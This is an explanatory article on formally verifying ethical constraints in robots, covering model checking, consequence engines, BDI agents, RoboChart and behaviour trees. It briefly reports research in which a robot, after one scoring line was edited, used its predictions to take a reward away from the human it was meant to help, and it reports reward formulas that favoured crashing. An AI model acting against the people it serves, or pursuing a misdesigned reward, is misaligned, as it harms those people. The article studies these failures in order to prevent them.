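# Transparent and formally analysable robot architectures for verifying ethical constraints

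## What does it mean to verify that a robot respects an ethical constraint?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. Since the mid-2010s, some computer scientists have applied it to the ethics of robots. In this field, an ethical constraint is a limit on a robot's actions that people adopt for an ethical reason, such as preventing injury or protecting privacy, and state precisely enough for a computer to check. Some researchers hold that such proofs are possible only for robots with the right kind of architecture, meaning how the software is divided into components and the rules by which they exchange information and control.

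Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that societies license or certify whatever can harm people, from chainsaws to surgeons. A driver, for example, takes an exam on the rules of the road. Ordinary licensing leaves a gap when a machine makes the decisions and no human is directly in control, hence the demand for proof that the machine will behave as the rules require.

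### A robot in a house

*The fridge door is open*, by Dixon, Webster and colleagues, describes how a Care-O-bot decides what to do. The Care-O-bot is a commercially available household robot, and researchers at the University of Hertfordshire ran this one in a suburban house near Hatfield. A database holds 31 default behaviours, each with preconditions and a list of actions. For example, if the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted the user, it turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and announces that the fridge door is open. When the preconditions of several behaviours hold at once, the robot runs the one with the highest priority. Answering the doorbell has priority 70, the fridge warning 60 and an errand to the kitchen 40.

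Roboticists describe this kind of operation as a repeating cycle of sensing, planning and acting. They usually split the software into three layers. The top layer chooses goals, such as alerting the user to the fridge. The middle layer breaks each goal into tasks, such as driving to the living room, speaking, and showing a menu on the screen. The bottom layer turns each task into motor actions. On the Care-O-bot, this layer is navigation software that uses laser range-finders to locate the robot, plan a path and steer around obstacles. The top layer works with yes-or-no facts, while the bottom layer works with continuous quantities such as distance and speed. Dixon and colleagues recommend verifying the robot's decisions rather than its low-level movement. Much of the literature does the same, often with a top layer containing a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions based on explicit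 beliefs, desires and intentions.

The house has more than 50 sensors. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) logged one person's stay of about four and a half days, and the 569 entries included trips to the toilet and the hours of sleep. Someone living with the robot might well insist on an ethical constraint, such as that it never enter the bedroom while they are dressing. There are several ways to write this constraint, including SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, but one logical formula is enough for a first look.

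### Testing and proof

A test shows whether the robot respected the constraint on one run, while formal verification covers every run. Let M be a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, and let φ be the property to be verified. An execution of M is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on that the model permits. The statement M ⊨ φ, read "M satisfies φ", means that φ holds in every execution of M, so a single execution that violates φ refutes it.

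Properties of this kind are about time, so researchers write them in a temporal logic. Three operators do most of the work:

- ○A: A holds in the next state.
- ◇A: A holds now or in some later state.
- □A: A holds now and in every later state.

The operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") can be defined in terms of each other using negation, since □A is equivalent to ¬◇¬A. Webster and colleagues use them to separate safety properties, □¬bad (something bad never happens), from liveness properties such as ◇good (something good eventually happens). The difference matters for testing because a test can catch a robot violating a safety property, but no finite test can show that the good event in a liveness property will never happen.

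*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) sets out the main ways to establish M ⊨ φ. A deductive proof describes the system with a logical formula ψ and derives φ from it. In model checking, a program explores every reachable state of M and looks for a violation of φ. A variant explores all executions of the actual program code instead of a separate model. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of the field, found that model checking was the most widely used approach for robots.

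### Four states and one bad step

A simplified model of the house has four states, determined by whether the robot is in the hall or the bedroom and whether the person is dressing. The robot's rule is to enter the bedroom from the hall only if it has an errand there and the person is not dressing, and to return to the hall after one step in the bedroom. The person may start or stop dressing at any step, and errands may turn up at any time.

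| State | Robot | Person | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | hall | not dressing | A, B, C, D |
| B | hall | dressing | A, B |
| C | bedroom | not dressing | A, B |
| D | bedroom | dressing | A, B |

The robot never spends two consecutive steps in the bedroom, so whenever it is there, it has just entered. The constraint therefore becomes □¬(in bedroom ∧ dressing), meaning that the model must never reach state D.

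The model checker begins at A, lists the states that can follow, and finds D among them. It stops and returns the trace A → D as a counterexample. In this trace, the sensors report that the person is not dressing, the robot sets off, and the person starts to dress during that same step. The rule fails because it checks whether the person is dressing only when the robot departs, but the constraint applies when the robot arrives. Testing could easily miss this flaw. If the person starts dressing during one entry in 200, a trial of 50 entries has about a 78 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong.

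Suppose the designers now make the robot knock and wait for an answer, and assume that a person who has let it in will not start dressing until it has left. This removes the step from A to D. From A, the checker reaches B and C, which lead only back to A and B, so there are no more states to check. By examining these three states, it has shown that the constraint holds in all of the infinitely many possible executions.

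But the repair changed the modelled person as much as the robot. If a real occupant says "come in" and then reaches for a shirt, the constraint is broken even though the proof is still valid.

### A proof is about the model

Dixon and colleagues translated the Care-O-bot's behaviours by hand into the input language of a model checker, producing a model with 130,593 reachable states. They checked seven properties, of which three were true and four were false. One of the false properties was that the robot eventually gets to the kitchen if the person tells it to go there, which seems a minimal requirement for a household robot. The robot may never get there because the doorbell or the fridge can trigger a higher-priority behaviour before it sets off or while it is on its way.

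Webster and colleagues checked nearly the same property on the same robot and found it true. It remained true as they refined their model of the occupant, up to a version with 133 combinations of overlapping activities and more than four million states. The results differ because the teams made different modelling assumptions, not because either made a mistake. Dixon and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the Webster model had one person choosing one action at a time and a doorbell that never rang. It also left out priorities and interruptions, so nothing could interfere with the errand. Dixon and colleagues let the sensors in their own model take any value at any moment, whereas Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors are always accurate, so the robot has a "belief" (a stored fact) for whatever is true in the house.

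So "the robot has been proved to obey" is risky shorthand for a statement about the model M. Anyone who receives the proof needs to know how the world can behave in M.

Adding detail to M takes more computing power. Every extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 50 independent on-off sensors give about a quadrillion combinations. The 2018 survey calls this state explosion potentially crippling and cites a domestic assistant whose model needed around 10,000 megabytes of memory for each safety property. Modellers therefore leave out details they judge irrelevant to whether φ holds. Dixon and colleagues, for example, dropped delays of a minute or less and modelled a 60-minute timer in 15-minute steps.

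### Ethical by design, or by reasoning

The bedroom rule makes the robot behave well even though its software has no concept of privacy. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents. Their designers have built in the ethical consideration, as with a cash machine that must pay out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots that they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information themselves and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Below these two categories are ethical impact agents, which merely have good or bad effects, like a watch that helps its owner arrive on time. Above them are full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

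An explicit version of the household robot would represent both privacy and safety as ethical principles. If it heard a crash from the bedroom while the person was dressing, it might rank a possible fall above privacy and go in, deliberately violating □¬(in bedroom ∧ dressing). Verification should instead check that whenever the robot chooses to enter while it believes the person is dressing, it also believes that the person may have fallen. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) makes the general point that verifying an implicit agent requires showing that certain behaviours never occur, whereas verifying an explicit agent requires showing that it always takes certain considerations into account.

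They then go too far for present purposes by counting an agent as explicit only if nobody can guarantee that it will choose an ethical action. A robotic floor cleaner proven never to push a toddler down the stairs is therefore implicit. This definition may suit lawyers who want to distinguish product defects from bad decisions, but it rules out any proof that an explicit agent always chooses ethically. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, stay closer to Moor: a system is explicit if it considers questions of right and wrong while deciding. Such systems can be model checked, and Dennis and Fisher give an example.

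Dennis and Fisher's robot had a governor, an ethical layer that compared proposed tasks before the robot carried one out. The governor ranked tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's survival third. Dennis and Fisher chose the laws for testing "despite their obvious shortcomings". They gave the governor two or three candidate tasks at a time, with every combination of judgements about which task was better under which law. The checker confirmed that if the governor picked a task that violated the third law, every alternative violated the first or the second.

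### The right property

That result shows that the governor applies Asimov's laws correctly. This is verification, which checks whether a system satisfies a stated property. Dennis and Fisher state plainly that they did not examine whether anyone should want a robot to follow those laws. That question belongs to validation, which checks whether the stated property is the one people wanted.

The toy robot can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose it waits in the hall, as the rule requires, with its camera pointing through the open bedroom door. It never enters while the person is dressing, so the formula holds in every execution, but the occupant would be justifiably angry. Model checking cannot reveal the problem because it only tests behaviour against the formula. Validation ends in a judgement, and Charisi and colleagues describe it as work with regulators, customers and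 users, by methods that include trials and assessments of trust and usability.

### The thesis

Researchers who want proofs of this kind tend to favour robots with a transparent, formally defined structure. The strong form of their view is that nobody can verify a robot's future conduct without such a structure. Charisi and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that regulators will need a robot's ethics in a readable code, and that formal verification of a system that learns will need a symbolic representation of what it has learned. They also allow that one can prove things about parts of a system and test the rest. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, are more cautious and describe a trade-off rather than a requirement. They observe that symbolic designs are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually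 scale better.

Transparency and formal analysability are separate requirements, and a design can meet either one without the other. Farrell and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted definition of transparency. Here, a design is transparent if a person can inspect what the robot believed, which options it had and why it chose one. A design is formally analysable if it has a mathematically defined meaning, so that one can prove or refute statements about all its possible behaviours.

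Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot to keep people (played by other small robots) from falling into a hole. They published its decision logic as a few lines of if-then text. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe by default; otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. This text is easy to read, but it could not be model checked as it stood, because its meaning was, in the words of Dennis and colleagues, "moderately clear, if informal", and because the robot ran in a physical arena with potentially infinitely many states. To get a formal model, M, that they could check, Dennis and colleagues had to write a small language with two exactly defined rules, re-implement the decision logic in it and replace the arena with a five-by-five grid.

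A neural network, by contrast, can be formally analysed even though no human can read its reasons off its weights. A trained network is a long chain of arithmetic with every number known, so whether any input in a given range can push the output past a given limit has a definite answer. Farrell and colleagues describe many tools that look for such answers, and a regular competition between them. The tools scale poorly to large networks and can express only limited kinds of properties, but when they succeed, they produce a proof about the network.

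These cases challenge the two halves of the thesis unequally. The formal half is nearly true by definition, since M ⊨ φ is meaningless without a model M. Transparency is not a condition of proof by definition. The case for it is much stronger as a condition of validation, because somebody has to read a rule before they can object to it.

Even the formal half doesn't settle how much of the robot to include in M. If a lock keeps the robot out of the bedroom whenever the person is dressing, a proof about the lock is enough, even if the robot's reasoning is opaque. But the explicit robot is supposed to go in when it believes that someone has fallen, so checking that constraint requires M to include the robot's beliefs.

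## Why is an opaque or improvised robot design hard to predict?

Opaque and improvised robot designs give a modeller little information. An opaque design makes decisions through arithmetic or code that nobody can follow. An improvised design is built piece by piece, without anyone deciding exactly what each piece does. The robot that keeps people out of a hole had some of both faults. Winfield, Blum and Liu describe how they built it in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), and Dennis and colleagues tried to verify it a year later, so the obstacles are documented.

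### A robot that simulates before it acts

The robot, a small wheeled machine called an e-puck, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square in the way. Other e-pucks stood in for humans. They drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles but could not sense the hole.

What set the robot apart was its "consequence engine". Every half second, the engine took everyone's position from a tracking system and simulated about 30 possible moves, each for 10 seconds into the future. It then scored the danger to the robot and to the human: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision, 10 for a fall into the hole. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the idea with four moves:

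| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The published if-then rule first compares the scores in the human's column. These differ, so the rule selects the action with the lowest score, and the robot moves ahead right. It risks a collision, although it would have been perfectly safe standing still. In the trials, the robot always avoided the hole when it was alone. When the experimenters added one human, the robot always rescued them.

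### Behaviour that no component contains

The rescue depends on both programs. The robot drives into the human's path, and the human's obstacle avoidance then turns the human away from the hole. Someone reading only one program could easily miss this.

Adding a second human produced stranger results. Both humans started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it, so the engine had no basis for choosing between them. In one run the robot went after both and saved neither. Yet it rescued at least one human in about 58 per cent of 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent. Winfield and colleagues attributed the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same time, so the engine sometimes detected one human's danger first and the robot went to help that one. It would probably have done worse if the starts had been perfectly regular.

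So the outcome depended on the engine's half-second cycle, small delays at the start and how the humans swerved. Farrell and colleagues see a similar risk whenever teams develop sensing, AI and control separately and then join them.

### Ethics mixed in with steering

The design used an if-then rule, but to handle 30 moves instead of four, Winfield and colleagues used potential functions, which are formulas that give every point in the arena a value. For each move, the robot added up weighted values for closeness to its goal, danger to itself, danger to the humans and closeness to the humans, then chose the move with the highest total.

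One of these terms pulled the robot towards a human in danger. Winfield and colleagues say it was not strictly necessary, but it made the robot react much faster. The term also affects which move is rated best, so an engineer who adjusts it for speed is changing the robot's ethics too, perhaps without noticing.

Dennis and colleagues wanted the ethical reasoning in a separate component, where they could check it. In their version, the consequence engine first removes every move that is ethically worse than another. Ordinary action selection then picks the remaining move that ends nearest the goal, so distance only decides between ethically equal moves and can't outweigh a danger.

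### Code without an exact meaning

They also had to rewrite the original Python engine in Java, because their model checker, AJPF, runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine. Everything involved in the check, including the arena, had to be in Java. The prototype took less than a week.

The obstacle was that the original engine lacked a precise meaning, not that it used Python. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe a 2019 redesign of the robot in which they wrote the ethical rules in a Python library that AJPF could translate.

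Middleware, the software that carries messages between components, also adds uncertainty. Many robots use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), in which the order of events depends on when messages arrive. In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark modelled on a self-driving car 20 times with the same software and workload. Its planning component receives six streams of messages. For 12 of the 15 pairs of streams, the frequency with which one stream came first varied by more than ten percentage points between runs, and for three the usual order reversed. Even after start-up, the average delay from laser scan to control signal ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds across runs.

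The order in which a robot processes messages can affect whether it acts safely. Teper and colleagues recount a hazard that earlier researchers found in Autoware.Auto, a driving system built on ROS 2. If a car receives commands to stop and then reverse but processes the reverse command first, it may try to reverse at high speed. The household robot could make a similar mistake if its planner received an errand just before the news that someone was dressing.

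Researchers can formally describe how a system behaves after it has been built. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes how Dust and colleagues modelled the ROS 2 scheduler as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They needed two models of the single-threaded scheduler because a new release had changed when the scheduler checks its timers. A proof about the old scheduler may not hold for a robot running the new release.

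Teper and colleagues instead ran the unmodified components under Lingua Franca, a language that fixes the order of events with a logical clock. The order was then identical in all 20 runs, but the average delay settled at about 101 milliseconds, longer than the steady average of any ordinary run.

### What a weighted sum hides

Suppose a robot adds up the danger scores in the table, counting danger to the human double, and picks the action with the lowest total. Ahead right scores 12, standing still and ahead left each score 20, and ahead scores 30. The robot picks ahead right, as the if-then rule would, so a tester might conclude that it puts humans first.

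The robot might instead have to choose between two other moves. One keeps the human safe but sends the robot into the hole, for a total of 10. The other keeps the robot safe but bumps into the human, for a total of 8. The robot picks the lower total and bumps into the human. For the human to come first in every case, the smallest step in human danger (4) must outweigh the largest step in robot danger (10), so the human's weight has to be more than 2.5 times the robot's. If the designers add a term for distance to the goal, the weight must rise again to cover the largest value that term can take. The number 2 in the code does not show which move the robot will choose or how large the weight needs to be.

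Dennis and colleagues replaced the sum with an explicit order of precedence. For each type of actor h, starting with humans, the engine keeps only these moves from the current set A:

keep(h, A) = {a ∈ A : danger(a, h) ≤ danger(a′, h) for every a′ ∈ A}

It then filters whatever is left in the same way for the next type, which here is robots. The paper acknowledges that well-chosen weights can produce the same behaviour, and that the 2014 robot had such weights. The list's advantage is that a reader can see the priority without doing the algebra.

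The list also doesn't allow a robot to come a little too close to a person to avoid its own destruction, because any harm to a human outranks any harm to a robot. Danger scores are still added together, because danger(a, h) is a total over everyone of type h. With the scores above, three humans in minor collisions come to 12 and one human in the hole comes to 10, so the engine would choose the fall.

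Badly chosen weights are common in at least one neighbouring field, reinforcement learning. There, a training program adjusts a controller to collect as much reward as possible, using a reward formula written by the designers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared how nine published formulas score a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. For example, a formula that awards one point per metre and subtracts 100 for a collision would give 400 points to a car that crashes after 500 metres and none to a parked car.

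None of the nine formulas required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, though these were research projects and one was a racing game. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their formulas by trial and error.

A small edit to a score can also reverse a robot's priorities. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot called Walter predicted a human player's actions to help her. After the experimenters changed the single line that rated how desirable each action was, Walter used the same predictions to take the reward for itself. According to Bremner and colleagues, explanations are often hard to extract from a scoring function and virtually impossible to extract from a neural network.

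### The five-by-five grid

Dennis and colleagues put the hole in the central square of their grid, with the robot and two humans in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because a human can fall when the hole lies directly between them and the robot. Dennis and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property: whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in. This held for both humans, but partly by luck, because whenever both were in danger at once, the robot had no safe path to the second.

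Exporting the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, showed that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. So in the model, at least one human is safe in every run and both are safe in about 28 per cent of runs. In the arena, at least one was safe in 58 per cent of runs and both were safe in 9 per cent.

The figures differ partly because the e-puck needed time to reach a human, whereas the robot on the grid crosses any distance in one step. The humans also moved differently. The e-pucks that played them drove steadily towards the hole, so small differences in how they started decided the outcome, whereas the humans on the grid move at random. The second human is at high risk because the robot's first move is always to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its goal, which leaves the hole between it and that human. Dennis and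 colleagues note that choosing at random among equally suitable squares would have changed the result.

To get a result that did not depend on the grid, they also tested the engine alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falling, the robot falling, a human colliding, and the robot colliding. AJPF covered all 65,536 resulting cases. The engine never selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole unless it predicted the same for every alternative. It never selected an action that it predicted would put the robot in the hole unless every alternative would do the same or harm a human.

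### When the robot is no longer the one in the plans

The Java consequence engine followed the if-then design, but the Python one that drove the e-puck used the weighted sum. Because the proof is about the Java version, it supports the published design but could not have revealed a badly chosen weight in the code that drove the robot.

Farrell and colleagues describe this as a gap between the system "as-intended" and "as-implemented", and it also occurs in ordinary software projects. *A MAPE-K-Based Method for Architectural Conformance Checking in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024) gives the example of a program whose plans included a master control loop, a subordinate loop and a manager to coordinate them. The code contained none of the three, so verifying the plans would have proved properties of parts that did not exist.

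Engineers can check for such departures while a robot is running. In a case study in *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026), they used a model to generate the software for a ground robot with 11 components, then deliberately let the software depart from the model. Monitoring detected the departure during operation. The components exchanged only placeholder messages, so the trial tested the robot's structure and provides little evidence about its behaviour.

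### A thousand clean trials

If a design resists proof, the obvious alternative is to test the robot many times. Suppose it violates a constraint with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

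After 1,000 trials without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3 per cent, or one violation in 334 trials. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 trials would be less than 5 per cent.

That is good enough for some purposes, but a household robot that enters the bedroom 20 times a day could have a violation rate of 0.3 per cent and walk in on someone dressing about 22 times a year. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a violation.

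The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but p depends on both the robot and its circumstances. Suppose the robot never enters at the wrong moment when its owner is alone, but does so on 10 per cent of entries when a guest is staying. A thousand trials without guests will all pass without this error. The bound of 0.3 per cent is correct for those conditions, but the error rate when a guest is staying is more than 30 times that bound. Updating the software or moving the furniture can also change p. In the e-puck's case, moving the hole can change it, because Winfield and colleagues had programmed the layout of the arena into the simulator in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in it.

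Independent trials are hard to achieve. Much of the variation in delay that Teper and colleagues measured came from the offset between two timers, which is set when the software starts. A thousand trials in one session would therefore share roughly the same offset, and restarting the robot could change it.

Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, give the example of a planner that, in simulation, sometimes uses an older camera image because the object detector ran slowly. If the older image leads to a fault, the fault may vanish when the tester repeats the run. They remove this variation by fixing when each component reads and writes, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. This makes faults much easier to track down, but a thousand repetitions with the same inputs now count as one trial, so the tester has to vary the inputs to learn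 more.

### What tests find that proofs miss

One argument for testing is that a physical trial includes everything the modeller left out. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, which its developers checked with proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical testbed. The limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

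In the arena, the e-puck sometimes divided its efforts between two humans and reached neither. The grid cannot reproduce this failure because a robot there arrives in one step and cannot change course on the way. The proof about the engine alone would not reveal it either, because it compares the options at a single moment, and a robot can follow the rule at every half-second choice and still save nobody.

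This is a strong reason to test, but it doesn't make the proofs redundant. The engine's 65,536 cases include combinations that might never occur in an arena, and 33 runs without a violation would only have shown that the violation rate was below about 9 per cent. Results from each method can also be used to correct the other. Farrell and colleagues cite a study of a robot that hands table legs to a person, in which the researchers used the results of proofs, simulations and physical experiments to improve the models and requirements used in the other methods. The next e-puck model would need a grid on which the robot takes several steps to reach a human and can switch targets on the way.

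## What must a robot architecture look like to be formally analysed?

Before the model checker AJPF could check the e-puck robot's ethical choices, Dennis and colleagues had to put those choices in a separate component, give its rules an exact meaning and list the outcomes it might predict. An architecture designed for analysis has these features from the start. Its requirements follow from M ⊨ φ, the statement that the model M satisfies the property φ. Someone has to be able to write M down, keep it small enough to explore and show that the running robot matches it.

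### From the formula to the design

M specifies which states can follow which, so every construct in the decision program needs a defined effect. Formal analysis also requires more than readable code. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, warns that reading an adaptive component's code may reveal little about how it will behave, and asks for a short formal description of what each component should do.

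Decision-making must also be separable from the rest of the robot. Fisher compares the decision component to an aircraft's pilot, who decides where to go and what to do in an emergency while the autopilot holds the course and height.

An older design, the hybrid automaton, has no such split. It is a state machine in which each state contains equations for continuous quantities such as speed. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) explains that this design is hard to check in pieces because, to analyse one state, a tool must work out every speed the robot could have on entering it, and those speeds depend on the states before it. In general, nobody can check the decision states alone, and a change to the steering can mean analysing everything else again.

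Once the decision component is separate from the rest of the robot, the checker can consider every input the component might receive instead of modelling the rest of the robot. This requires an explicit interface, which is a complete list of the information that goes in and the commands that come out. If the navigation software could also change the component's memory through an unlisted channel, the robot could do things that the checker never explored. Engineers can also add a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

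The inputs must be finite too, and raw sensor readings are practically endless. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked on satellite software in which an "abstraction engine" sits between the sensors and the decision component. It receives readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 and passes on facts such as "a thruster is broken". The checker can then try every combination of facts. Some combinations may be physically impossible, which can cause false alarms but doesn't invalidate a proof, since the proof covers all the possible ones as well. A badly chosen threshold is a worse problem. If the engine reports a healthy thruster as broken, the satellite may make a poor decision that is still consistent with the proof.

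Finally, the model M must match the code that runs on the robot. A checker can run the program itself, as AJPF does, although this is typically much slower than checking a separate model. Engineers can also generate the model and the code from one source, or have the robot execute the model directly.

### One cycle of a BDI agent

A BDI agent repeats a short reasoning cycle: it reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, selects a plan and acts. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) writes a plan as π = (τ, γ, β), where τ is the trigger, γ is the condition and β is the body. The robot adopts π as an intention when an event matches τ and the robot's beliefs B satisfy γ (B ⊨ γ). It then carries out β.

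Dennis, Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a collapsed building, simplified to a grid of three squares by three. Its goal is to be able to leave. Apart from the plan that takes it to its first square, it has four plans for this goal:

| The robot believes that ... | so it ... |
|---|---|
| no human is in its square and other squares are unchecked | records its square as empty, records that it is in an unchecked square and drives there |
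| no human is in its square, and this is the last one to check | records its square as empty |
| a human is in its square | records that it has found the human |
| every square is empty | records that it can leave |

Suppose that the robot has recorded six squares as empty and is standing in the seventh.

1. **Perceive.** The robot polls its sensors, which detect no human.
2. **Update beliefs.** It adds no belief about a human. From its records, it infers that two squares are still unchecked and that it cannot yet call the whole area empty.
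3. **Select a plan.** The goal of leaving triggers all four plans, but only the plan in the top row has a condition that holds.
4. **Act.** The robot records the seventh square as empty, replaces the belief that it is there with the belief that it is in the eighth, and tells its motors to drive to the eighth.

The goal remains, so the cycle begins again. If the robot had seen a human, it would have recorded the find, which would have triggered a different plan, sending the location to a second robot that lifts rubble.

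The details vary between languages. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), the agent drops any goals it has achieved, handles one event and executes one step of one intention. Separate functions choose the event, the plan and the intention. Someone has to define these functions or let the checker try every choice, because choosing a different plan when two apply can change what the robot does.

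To check the search robot, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had AJPF supply both possible inputs, human and no human, whenever the robot read its sensors. AJPF proved that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares.

That second result would hold even if the robot's wheels were jammed, because the plan in the top row updates the robot's belief about its position before the motors run. The belief comes from the decision to move, not from a sensor. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They replace the property □¬bad with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, and they state separately any assumption that its beliefs are correct.

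The cycle also makes BDI agents transparent, because a log of it contains the beliefs the robot held, the plans available and the condition that decided between them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) builds a design around such a log. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions, learned software does narrower jobs such as classifying images, and both the agent and a component that produces explanations receive a copy of all information.

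Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. An inspector might ask why it cannot go to a particular waypoint. The rover would try out the instruction without moving, find the condition that fails and reply that its map puts the waypoint too close to a storage drum. The design had not yet been built, and they note that such dry runs would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. A log of the agent's beliefs would also show only that the classifier reported a drum, not why it classified that shape as one.

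### State machines that come with a translation

Many roboticists draw a controller as a state machine, with boxes for states and arrows for transitions, but the drawings are often informal. RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, keeps this notation and gives each part a mathematical meaning.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a RoboChart module as a robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform represents the physical robot by listing the variables the software can read, the operations it can call and the events it can react to. State machines define how each controller behaves. *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP* (2018) shows a state machine for a robot that looks for dangerous chemicals and drops flags where it finds them. The machine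 stores the latest gas reading, its intensity, the status of the analysis and the direction the robot is pointing. An arrow between states can carry a trigger, a guard and an action. If the trigger event occurs while the guard is true, the machine performs the action and moves to the next state.

A program called RoboTool translates the diagram automatically into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a process algebra. In a process algebra, a system is a set of processes that interact by exchanging events, and there are exact rules for combining them. A model checker called FDR then compares the robot's process Q with a specification P, which is also a process. In the simplest comparison, Q refines P if everything Q can do is something P allows:

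P ⊑ Q if and only if traces(Q) ⊆ traces(P)

A trace is a sequence of observable events. For the household robot, P might repeat the sequence *knock, answer, enter, leave* forever. A robot that can perform *knock, enter* has a trace that P lacks, so FDR would report it. A robot that never moves would pass, because its only trace is the empty sequence, which is also a trace of P. FDR can catch this robot with a richer comparison that also records which events a process can refuse. The motionless robot would then fail because it refuses every event, including the initial knock, which P never refuses.

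RoboTool also produces PRISM models for answering questions about probability. *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017) describes how to generate controller code from the same diagrams. The proof then applies to the robot only if the translations to the model and to the code give the diagrams the same meaning.

Automatic translation doesn't remove the need for experts. Yan and colleagues say that simple checks, such as whether the software can get stuck, need little knowledge of the generated CSP, but that complex refinement properties require an understanding of its structure and naming conventions. They therefore provide templates that turn structured English requirements into formal ones.

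A RoboChart model shows which event caused each change of state and which parts of the software can communicate. It shows less about the robot's reasons than a BDI agent does. An inspector can see that the robot moved from "searching" to "waiting" because a guard was true, but has to infer what goal this served. The basic model also leaves out physics. It includes the platform's "move" operation, but other models are needed to represent whether the wheels slip.

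### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees have become a popular alternative to state machines in robotics. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A regular signal, called a tick, starts at the root and passes down the branches to the leaves, which check conditions or perform actions. Each node returns success, failure or running. A sequence node runs its children in order until one returns failure or running, while a selector node runs its children in order until one returns success or running.

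A tree for the household robot could have a selector at the root with two children. The left child is a sequence that checks whether the person is dressing and then waits in the hall. The right child is the errand to the bedroom. While the person is dressing, the check succeeds, the waiting action returns "running" and the tick never reaches the errand. When the person has finished, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the selector moves on to the errand. A reader can see the priority from the layout, because the selector tries its children from left to right.

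But some trees contain nodes with memory, which resume a running child at the next tick and skip the checks to its left. Serbinowska and colleagues found that this caused a fault in a drone controller from another verification project. When the battery was low, the tree started a navigation task. If the battery then became critical, the tree resumed that task without repeating the battery checks, and the drone failed to land. The original project had not checked any property about the battery.

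Serbinowska and colleagues also rewrote the tree to move this memory onto the blackboard, a store of variables that all the nodes share. This change made the design easier to both inspect and analyse. The new tree had about 80 times fewer reachable states, and the time to verify the drone's height limit fell from 87 seconds to half a second.

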